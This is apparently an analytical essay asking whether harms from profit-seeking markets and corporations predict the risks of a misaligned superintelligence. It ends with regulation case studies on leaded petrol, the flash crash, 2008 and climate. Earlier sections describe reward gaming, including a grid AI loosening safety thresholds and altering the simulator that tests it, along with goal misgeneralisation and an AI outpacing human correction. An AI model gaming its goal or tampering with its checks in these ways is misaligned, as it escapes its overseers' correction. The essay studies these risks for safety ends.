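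The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the result depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose people value the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, subject to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and a system maximises happiness alone. If neither can fall below zero, happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. People who started with 3 of each lose, since their total drops from 6 to 4.25, but people who started with 2 of each gain slightly, since their total rises from 4. If beauty could fall to −10, both groups would end up with a total of about −5.7. The theorem is frightening only where something the objective omits can become very bad, as the supply of food or breathable air can.

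Neth also points out that compactness excludes any measure of welfare with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly go wrong there too. The theorem therefore covers too few cases, and it describes only where the process ends, not whether the damage takes a week or a thousand years.

The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees up resources for the goal. In a factory, this is true of clean air but only partly true of the workers' health, because a factory whose workers are all ill makes nothing. Owners who care only about profit therefore have some reason to protect their workers' health, even though profit doesn't include it. A superintelligence that could run everything with machines would not have that reason to protect people's health.

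### Goals that leave nothing out

An AI system that learned from human writing everything that people value could still work against them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) examines a system that cares about every attribute people care about but trades them off differently. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, it gets its best score by buying the cheapest ingredients and giving up on satisfaction entirely.

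Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that such goals exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Some of the goals they constructed are very strange, matching human values almost everywhere but rating the worst possible state of the world very highly. A system that values everything people value is also safer in one respect, because it will end in a state where no valued attribute could rise without another falling.

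In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a more pessimistic result for systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They imagine an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. An engineer who noticed could forbid both tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable system has too many others for anyone to list in advance, and that describing a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information.

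Marklund and colleagues' main proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Human judgements are much more regular. For example, someone who learns that people dislike blackouts in London can guess what they think of blackouts in Leeds. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the problem remains, but they leave more realistic kinds of learning to future work. They also concede that most cases of AI systems gaming their goals have been harmless so far, and that developers could usually fix them. In their model, an AI with limited abilities can do better than no AI even when its goal is crude. But as with the firm that pollutes a river, good results at low power don't rule out disaster when the AI becomes more powerful.

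### Remedies in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can avoid the bad outcome in their model. One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute that its score omits. A higher score then always means a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. This fails against a robot that destroys things for tiny gains, because people would have to switch it off at once. It works if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in its goal. People should then tell it to pursue whatever they currently care about most, relative to the resources it requires, and change the instructions as their priorities change. In the recommender example, they would ask for revenue and engagement at first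 and stop when all four attributes reached 5. Combining both remedies leads to the best achievable state.

People can revise the goal only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than they can react and doesn't stop them from giving new instructions. A tax on smoke revises a factory's goal, and governments have usually had years to introduce one while the factory kept operating at human speed. The theorem is about fixed goals, so it applies to a superintelligence only if people cannot or do not correct its goal in time.

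### Contracts and unwritten rules

Neither an employment contract nor an AI's objective can cover every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting and enforcement are expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday" doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Designers of AI objectives face similar limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in these objectives are routine and largely unavoidable.

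Paying more for the part of a job that is easy to measure can make the rest worse, so a weaker incentive sometimes produces a better result. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this idea to explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. Teachers whose pay depends on scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the same could apply to a self-driving car. Speed is easier to measure than consideration for other drivers, so rewarding the car strongly for speed could make it less considerate.

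Contracts between people still work fairly well because unwritten rules fill the gaps, as they do for the gardener who knows not to use poison. People who break these rules risk penalties. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, since she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot that gets points only for moving boxes would knock over a vase in its path.

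A list of values wouldn't be enough to fix the robot, since the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for patients who are bleeding to death, nobody would mind the robot breaking the vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed that AI systems learn how a community would judge an action and count its disapproval against the action. Current language models can predict such judgements in many ordinary cases. But it is easier to make a system predict disapproval than to make it act accordingly, and it isn't obvious that a fine or a bad reputation would deter a machine.

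### Badly chosen and badly learned goals

So far the trouble has come from the goal that people chose. In one case, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, although the designers wanted it to finish the race. The system found that it could score highly by circling around targets without ever finishing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a different failure, in which a system learns the wrong goal from correct instructions. One example is the agent that ignored the coin after researchers moved it. Its designers had correctly rewarded it if and only if it collected the coin, but going to the end of the level had worked just as well during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in the same system.

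A badly learned goal can do more harm as the system becomes more competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is desirable. Improving the first model normally makes the system's behaviour better, but if the second is wrong, the improvement helps the system achieve the wrong outcome.

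The profit motive has no exact counterpart to this. Nobody has to guess whether a firm has secretly learned to pursue something other than profit, as developers must with an AI model's goal. Managers sometimes prefer a grand headquarters to a higher dividend, but the owners can read the accounts, and a firm that loses money for long enough will close. *A market is a neural network* offers a looser parallel. Car buyers expected Volkswagen to make good cars at competitive prices, but it installed software that cheated emissions tests. To the public, the firm had behaved well in the test and differently on the road. But Volkswagen's aim was ordinary profit, which regulators could have predicted. If an AI system had learned the wrong goal, they might have no such clue about where to look.

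### What corrects markets

Markets also differ from the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because people constantly change firms' incentives. When customers tire of a product, they stop buying it and its price falls. In the discussion under *A market is a neural network*, one participant noted that markets are always in training, whereas developers train a neural network before releasing it. Trade also requires consent. A baker can't make anyone buy bread, so customers can refuse any deal they think would leave them worse off. If she sells bad bread, a rival can take her customers, and a customer who falls ill can sue her.

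These protections work best for people who take part in the trade. Neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke but buy nothing from it can't take their business elsewhere, and courts can help them only if the law gives them a claim.

Some of the protections that limit harm from companies also apply to AI today. Customers can cancel a subscription, developers can retrain a model, and courts can hold companies liable. But the developer's customers are not the only people at risk, so *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) counts expected losses that a developer's private return leaves out. A superintelligence that could take what it needed would not depend on anyone's consent, so customers would be no better protected than people who had never dealt with the developer.

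### How much of the general rule survives

The pessimist's first premise is true if it means that unregulated markets damage *some* things that profit doesn't include. It doesn't follow that these markets do more harm than good, as the example of the firm that causes £3 of harm per unit shows.

The second premise is too broad. Strongly pursuing an incomplete goal damages what the goal leaves out if the omitted things compete with the goal for resources and nobody corrects the goal before the damage becomes serious. In the factory example, clean air met both conditions, but the workers' health only partly met the first, because the owners needed people who could work.

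This narrower rule still covers both markets and AI, and it clarifies what a pessimist has to show. It is easier to argue that a superintelligence would compete with people for resources, since it could use energy and land for almost any goal and might not need people at all. Whether anyone could correct it in time is much harder to settle from the economics of markets, because the people who correct markets have never faced a firm that could outthink them all. And a system that had learned most of what people value, with roughly the right weights, might leave out too little for the rule to matter.

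## Whether corporations and markets are already superintelligent

The pessimist's third premise is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals more strongly than any market does, and that its goals would be no more complete than profit. The first of these claims would be false if corporations or markets were already superintelligent. People could then learn roughly what to expect from AI by looking at existing companies.

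MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, argues that groups of people can do things far beyond any individual, and that people have been able to build such superintelligences for about 100,000 years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, from science to social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, in his view, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

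A definition can't settle how dangerous corporations are. It is more useful to ask which abilities a superintelligence would have that corporations and markets lack.

### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

*Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. A speed superintelligence could do what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller intellects and be especially good at tasks that they could split up and do side by side. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

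Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the examples that they can design every part of a smartphone and sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom's definition, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, requires performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Today's corporations are current systems, so none can meet it. The threshold also changes over time, and Bostrom thought that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. His disagreement with MacIver is therefore partly about where to set the threshold.

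Corporations don't have superhuman speed. AISafety.info notes that a company will never write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Engineers distinguish between throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, and latency, the time a single piece of work takes. A thousand bakers can make a thousand loaves in the time one baker needs for one, but no loaf is ready any sooner. Companies can have enormous throughput, but their latency is usually higher than a single person's.

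*Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with the theft of some chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the organisation contributes no new thinking at that moment. Its managers did the thinking months or years earlier, when they decided on procedures and staffing. Software would not have this limit. According to the same guide, a digital mind could use components about ten million times faster than neurons, although it wouldn't necessarily think that much faster.

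Quality of thought is harder to measure. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* used lists of important discoveries to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since nobody can read or even notice most of what other scientists publish. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick) said that each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last. The estimate fits both explanations, so it doesn't show how much intelligence a group gains by growing, but it does suggest that twice as many people are unlikely to produce twice as many great ideas.

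### Aircraft design and chess

Yudkowsky compared corporations with AI in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference website he helped to found. His main distinction is between tasks that people can divide and tasks that they can't. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat the rest of the world in a game in which his opponents voted on their moves over the internet.

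A group can still gain something on such tasks if everyone suggests an idea and somebody picks the best. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this to see how much a group gains by growing. If people's ideas have an average quality of 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of two ideas will average about 106 points, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132. If all eight billion people on Earth contributed, the best idea would average about 164, less than 40 points above the best of a hundred.

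Even this is optimistic, because people with the same training tend to think of the same ideas, and whoever chooses between the ideas has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator first took for a mistake, but that turned out to be crucial to winning the game. A committee of human players would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

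Google owned AlphaGo, so a corporation did beat Lee Sedol. Companies can overcome the limits of their staff by building AI, but this is evidence about what AI can do rather than what organising people can do. Miles left companies' use of AI out of the comparison to keep it simple.

Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He offers no measurements, and board games may be a misleading guide. Both players in a game of Go can see the whole board, whereas a company's strategy may depend on facts that only its salespeople or engineers know. The employees of a large company together know more of these facts than any one of them does, but the facts don't always reach the people who need them. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as AIs built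 out of people, and says they are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

### Efficient share prices and inefficient firms

Yudkowsky's test for a superintelligence is whether people can spot its mistakes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two versions of this test. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could have used your reasoning to correct it. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. Relative to most people, a modern chess program meets this standard in chess. When it makes a move that looks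 foolish, an ordinary player should assume he has missed something.

Share prices are close to epistemically efficient. Nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of the largest American companies a month ahead. The prices are often wrong, but if traders could tell whether a price was too high or too low, they would buy or sell until the error disappeared.

A company's shares can be correctly priced while the company is making a mistake that everybody can see. Suppose that its shares would be worth £120 under a competent chief executive and are worth £100 under the present one. If there is a 10% chance that the board is about to replace him, the fair price is £102. A trader can't profit from knowing how bad he is, because the price already reflects it. When the board does replace him, the price jumps to £120. Yudkowsky notes that such jumps are common and that the mistakes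 behind them have often gone on for years because, he says, traders can't make money by correcting them. That is a little too strong, since some investors specialise in buying enough shares to force a chief executive out. But doing so is slow and expensive, so many mistakes survive.

If companies were instrumentally efficient, a government could get the best nuclear power plant anyone can imagine by writing a contract that rewarded a company for designing it. No experienced buyer of power plants would expect this to work. Companies therefore fail Yudkowsky's test for superintelligence, which requires instrumental as well as epistemic efficiency, even when their share prices are epistemically efficient.

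### What a corporation can't do

Because corporations consist of people, they have many of the abilities that make people dangerous, including making plans, understanding the wider world and deceiving others. To show what they lack, Yudkowsky compares them with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

A superintelligent AI could think so fast that people and companies would have no time to react. It could also apply one very large mind to a problem, whereas a company has to hire more people, who must explain things to one another in words. As more computers became available, the AI could copy itself, and the copies could cooperate perfectly, unlike employees, who have interests of their own. Even if a company could gain from having a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison while much of the profit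 went to others. Laws and public anger can restrain a company even when a crime would be profitable, because they affect its managers personally.

A paperclip maximiser could also improve its basic methods of thinking. Yudkowsky argues that this could turn a small lead over rival AI projects into a huge one. At the ten thousand times human speed that MIRI imagines, a two-month lead would allow the equivalent of more than 1,600 years of human thinking. A corporation, by contrast, deals with other companies, governments and trading partners whose members think as fast as its own.

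The paperclip maximiser would be willing to kill everyone, including the people who built it. Tobacco companies have done great harm to outsiders, but their directors and employees would have refused a plan that would kill them too. This limits the harm a company will do, but it doesn't protect outsiders from harms that the staff will accept.

Some of these differences are much more certain than others. Speed and copying are ordinary properties of software, and companies already run many copies of one AI model at once. Perfect cooperation is less certain, because copies that work on different tasks and see different information might disagree. The huge lead depends on a fast takeoff. The willingness to kill everyone is an assumption of the thought experiment, so it can't be evidence that a real AI system would have such a goal.

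Some governments are also more powerful than any corporation. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* makes this point in reply to Grace, who cites companies' record as a reason to doubt the case for AI risk. The governments of the United States and China are far larger than any company and have armies. But governments also think at human speed and need many people to carry out their plans, so even the most powerful state lacks most of what is on Yudkowsky's list.

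### Danger below full efficiency

An unsigned reply in the discussion of Arbital's efficiency page objects that hardly any argument about AI risk depends on efficiency. Efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects that people worry about, but a system could be dangerous, or economically valuable, long before it was better than people in every way. On this view, showing that companies are inefficient does little to undermine the comparison.

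The reply also recommends thinking of AI as an "idealized corporation" instead of an idealised human, while granting that neither picture is great. It doesn't explain why in detail, but a corporation has an official goal and no feelings of its own, so someone who pictures one is less likely to expect an AI to get bored or pity its victims. The reply adds that many methods for aligning AI should also work on organisations, and that a really good proposal for aligning organisations would be worth studying for AI.

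An unsigned reply to this concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. It defends the concept of efficiency as a likely result of enough intelligence and as a check on careless predictions. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser would trade peacefully with people to get more steel. If a listener can think of a plan that would produce more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong, since the AI could have thought of that plan too. The reply also describes efficiency as a useful way to distinguish a superintelligence from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people treat as equally dangerous.

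The objection is right that an AI system wouldn't have to be perfect to overpower people, just as a gang can rob a bank without planning the best possible robbery. But this doesn't make corporations and superintelligence equally dangerous, because one imperfect system can be far more capable than another. The pessimist's third premise depends only on this difference in capability.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended a similar comparison. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the metaphor of a misaligned AI as a bad employee "not that bad", and thought he might disagree with some others in his field about this. He also said the comparison could become frightening. If AI systems wanted paperclips and people wanted to flourish, the future might be a compromise, which might be worse for people the more competent the AI systems were.

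### Markets and scattered knowledge

Markets have different strengths from corporations. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices combine knowledge that no single person has. When a flooded mine makes copper more expensive, a plumber who knows that plastic pipes will work for this week's job uses them instead, without hearing of the flood. To get the same result, a planner would have to collect millions of such facts, many of which would be out of date by the time they arrived.

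Markets set prices better than any person or company can, so they have at least one superhuman ability. But when the price of copper rises, a plumber still has to decide what to do about it, because the price doesn't contain a plan. As Arbital points out, market prices don't choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on an asset market and get a reactor design that no engineer could improve. The market as a whole also has no plan to hide from a regulator, although the companies in it can hide theirs.

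Prices also reflect knowledge only about things that people trade, so they leave out how much the coal factory's neighbours would pay for clean air.

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls markets superintelligent. It defines "superintelligent" as "more intelligent than" and measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services. Markets produce much more than unorganised people could, so by this measure they are more intelligent. The post adds that markets improve themselves exponentially, since world output grows exponentially, and that market failures show how hard they are to align. It also describes them as black boxes, because no one person knows how a pencil gets made. The post argues that these four features are supposed to make AI dangerous, yet people have survived centuries of markets, so the features can't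 be enough to threaten human existence.

The measure is too generous. A country that discovers oil produces more without becoming more intelligent, and two people can carry a sofa that neither could lift alone. The post also compares markets with unorganised people, whereas a superintelligence would have to outdo the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No market can write a novel or negotiate a treaty, although people in markets can. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, which gives people time to write new laws.

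The post does refute the claim that those four features, described so loosely, are enough to cause a catastrophe. A more careful pessimist would have to say how fast the system improves and what it can do that people can't stop.

### Is capital an artificial intelligence?

Some writers make the stronger claim that capital itself is a kind of artificial mind. The philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a process that feeds on its own growth. "Growth is its essence", he writes in a passage quoted in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024). In another passage, he treats production for profit as a thin cover for production for its own sake, which implies that people serve capital more than they benefit from it.

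Carissimo and Korecki try to make the idea precise with mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. They divide capital into small units, like the pennies in a currency. Each unit gives whoever controls it some information about the world and some possible actions, and an action may produce more units. People, companies and nations are "agents of capital" if they control units and try to gain more. Each agent tries to maximise the total of its future gains, where a gain *r* that arrives after *t* years counts as *γ*^*t* × *r*. *γ* is between 0 and 1, and is higher for more patient agents. For an agent with *γ* = 0.9, £100 now plus £100 next year is worth £190, and with *γ* = 0.5 it is worth £150.

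Carissimo and Korecki distinguish two ways in which agents choose their actions. A factory owner who refuses to dump waste because she thinks it wrong uses a qualitative process, which they believe nobody can reduce to numbers. A program that recommends videos to maximise advertising revenue uses a quantitative one. Carissimo and Korecki conclude that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that its decisions come from quantitative processes.

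This doesn't show that capital is superintelligent, or even very intelligent. Carissimo and Korecki count every quantitative process as a form of optimisation, so a shopkeeper who always adds 20% to what she paid would make capital slightly more artificially intelligent. They also assume, rather than infer from evidence, that agents of capital pursue accumulation. They admit that their definition refers to itself, and leave checking the model against events such as economic crises for later work.

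They do give one reason to think that capital has "something akin to a will of its own". Most people want to protect the environment and avoid war, yet capital keeps growing by damaging nature and selling weapons. But externalities such as the coal factory's smoke can explain the damage to nature even if capital has no will.

Part of the model counts against treating capital as a single mind. Carissimo and Korecki note that the extent of agency can fall when capital is divided among many agents and rise when it is combined. Millions of owners, many of them rivals, control the world's capital. A superintelligence that could direct all its resources towards one plan would be more of an agent than capital is now.

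Carissimo and Korecki also raise a problem with treating prices as a summary of what people want. In a financial bubble, an asset's rising price makes more people want it, and their demand pushes the price higher. Prices then shape the preferences they are supposed to reflect, so even the market's one superhuman ability is less reliable than it looks.

### Organisations that improve themselves

If intelligence leads to self-improvement and then to an intelligence explosion, intelligent organisations should already have undergone one. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that many organisations are more intelligent than any human and already try to increase their intelligence. They hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research.

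The post reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI risk at MIRI. He denied that organisations are superintelligent, since no company is better than people at everything from composing music to proving theorems. He added that skulls limit the size of human brains, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The post replies that an organisation needs only the skills that serve its goals, and that companies also own warehouses full of computers. Both replies are reasonable, but if computers do a company's thinking, the company is no longer a good example of what organising people can achieve.

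How far a company can improve itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose a company's first reorganisation raises its ability by 10 points and each later one achieves half as much as the one before. However many times it reorganises, it will never gain more than 20 points in total. If each reorganisation instead achieved 10% more than the one before, the company's ability would keep growing until it ran out of some other resource it needed.

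Companies seem closer to the first case. They can improve their procedures and tools, but their staff still do most of the important thinking, and a company can't redesign its employees' brains. Yudkowsky observes in Arbital that attempts to improve thinking within a company tend to produce bureaucracy instead. An AI system that did AI research could improve the system that does the thinking, which might put it in the second case. Nobody knows whether it would, since good ideas in AI research could become harder to find.

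The history of organisations is therefore some evidence that not every intelligent system will improve itself explosively. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI developers can change the part that has held organisations back.

### Which abilities make the difference

Either of two abilities of a superintelligence would free the coal factory's owners from a limit that has restrained real factories. If they could think and act thousands of times faster, they could find a way around each new rule before the council met to discuss the last one. If they no longer needed workers or customers, they would lose their selfish reason to keep people healthy, and a strike or boycott wouldn't hurt them.

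Perfectly loyal copies would add to the danger, because no manager would refuse an order or warn the neighbours. Superhuman quality of thought might be worse, since inspectors could approve a harmful plan without understanding it. Corporations offer little guidance here, because none has ever produced ideas that its own members couldn't follow. Self-improvement matters mainly because it could provide the other abilities quickly. Size alone matters less, because people have long experience of organisations with hundreds of thousands of members.

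The first half of the third premise is therefore well supported, if somebody builds a superintelligence. But these abilities don't make a system's goal incomplete. A system that valued clean air could use the same speed and skill to clean up the factory, so pessimists need evidence about how developers train AI to defend the other half of the premise.

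## How harmful markets have been brought under control

The pessimist's fourth premise is that what has kept markets tolerable would be missing or too weak for a superintelligence. To test this, we need to know what has restrained markets and how long that took. Four useful cases are leaded petrol, the stock market's flash crash of 2010, the financial crisis of 2008 and greenhouse gas emissions.

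### The tools of regulation

A government that taxes a factory's smoke has to measure the smoke and put a rough price on the harm. A ban is simpler, but it works best when the factory has another way to make its goods.

The government can also let the neighbours sue. Liability encourages the owners to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of. It fails if the neighbours can't prove which factory made them ill, or if the damage exceeds everything the owners have. A firm worth £1 million can lose only £1 million, whether it does £2 million of harm or £2 billion.

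Disclosure rules make firms publish what they emit, owe or sell. The rules only work if somebody acts on the information, such as a lender who refuses a loan. Stock exchanges also use automatic pauses. Their computers stop trading when prices cross a preset threshold, before anybody has worked out what is wrong.

### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 because it stopped engines from knocking. They learned almost at once that it was dangerous. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The industry briefly paused production, then resumed it.

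In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that harm to the public would be harder to notice than harm to refinery workers. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. He was right. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which is above the 3.5 micrograms at which the United States now recommends intervention.

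Few children exposed to leaded petrol seemed ill, and no parent could have traced a slightly lower test score to passing cars, because the damage is visible only in averages. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half points each. The refiners' own children breathed the same air, but since nobody could see the harm, even self-interest gave refiners little reason to prevent it.

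The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed health-based limits on lead in gasoline in February 1972, almost 47 years after Henderson's warning. Hanson, the official who drafted them, had trouble finding scientists who would support them in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency went ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing sensible precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued, but an appeals court upheld the limits in 1976. The agency also had some luck, because carmakers had begun to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to reduce other pollution.

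Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations started a worldwide campaign against it in 2002. Once a government acted, exposure could fall quickly. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, and that within a year the share of children with high blood lead fell from 57.8% to 25.7%. But the damage already done is irreversible, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, which also calls for action on the lead that light aircraft still emit.

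### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Lead did its damage over decades, whereas the flash crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes. At 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was about 3.9% below the previous day's close. By 2:47 it had lost another 573 points and was down 9.16%, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

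Prices had fallen first in Chicago, where investors trade futures, which are contracts whose value depends on a share index. Duffy (2010), who then chaired the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the Senate that the main contract fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second at 2:45:28 New York time. This set off an automatic safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds so that buyers could return. The price then recovered.

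Shares took longer to recover. The Dow reached its low more than a minute after the pause, and some shares changed hands for a penny or less. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, reported in her *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the prices of 326 securities fell by more than 60% and that the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades. The exchanges also had a rule, dating from 1988, that stopped all share trading after a large fall, but its lowest threshold was 10%, so the fall of 9.16% didn't trigger it.

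Less than two weeks after the crash, the SEC published proposed rules to halt trading in any share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Just over six weeks after the crash, the exchanges began to apply them to the largest companies. In November the SEC required brokers to check customers' orders for dangerous errors before sending them to an exchange. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) describes the more permanent system that followed. The system blocks trades in most large companies' shares at prices more than 5% from their average over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the limit for over 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Market-wide halts now begin when the market falls 7%.

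Explaining the crash took much longer than stopping it. According to the CFTC, which regulates futures, the joint report on its causes was released on 30 September, nearly five months after a fall that had lasted minutes. In 2015 prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The exchange in Chicago could stop the crash before anyone understood it because every trade in its futures went through its own computers.

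Pauses also have limits. They can give frightened traders time to think, but they can't remove a good reason for fear, such as a pandemic. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, pauses stopped trading across the whole American share market four times. Sidley (2020), a law firm, notes that on three of those days prices rose slightly after trading resumed, then fell again. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile just after the market reopened, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen furthest. Its results suggest that the halts helped on the whole.

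### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis came from risks that no single firm could see. Suppose three banks each insure £10 million of mortgages with the same company, which has £12 million. Each bank checks and finds that the insurer could pay its claim. If house prices then fall everywhere, the banks together claim £30 million and the insurer fails. Each bank's accounts were accurate, but it needed the other two banks' accounts to see the risk.

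The American insurer AIG was in a similar position. It had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official investigation, found that nobody had required AIG to hold reserves against them. A law passed in 2000 had banned federal and state regulation of such contracts. ThinkAdvisor (2011) quotes the commission's finding that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of a $79 billion exposure to mortgage-related securities. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the commission also blamed AIG's success in choosing a weak federal regulator.

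Officials knew little more than the managers did. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out who would lose money on Lehman's derivatives. The collapse was fast because large firms depended on borrowing they had to renew every night, so a lender who became nervous could refuse to lend the next day.

Some of the danger was visible, however. Executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognised well before the crisis that some of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but kept making them. The commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had often failed to use powers they already had. It also described how the financial industry, which spent billions of dollars on lobbying and campaign contributions, had helped weaken the rules. The commission's Republican members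 dissented, and three of them put more weight on a credit bubble well beyond the United States.

Governments stopped the collapse with public money rather than the usual tools of regulation. By then, nearly $11 trillion of American household wealth had disappeared, according to Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, and about four million families had lost their homes. Household wealth later recovered, though not always for the households that had lost it. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which made firms report their swaps and settle many of them through central clearing houses, so that someone could add up the claims on a company like AIG.

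### Greenhouse gases

Governments signed a United Nations convention on climate change in 1992. Since then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half. The harm builds up slowly, as it did with lead, but it is much easier to see, because scientists have measured the rising level of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. People have had time and information, so the failure to cut emissions must have other causes.

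IISD, a research institute, reports that UN officials see the campaign against leaded petrol as a possible model for phasing out coal. Encouragingly, every country eventually gave up leaded petrol, including poor ones with weak governments. But unleaded petrol was a cheap substitute that worked in most existing cars, whereas replacing coal requires new power stations and often new power lines. Shanghai's ban also protected its own children even while other cities kept using lead. Most of the climate benefit of closing a coal plant goes to people in other countries.

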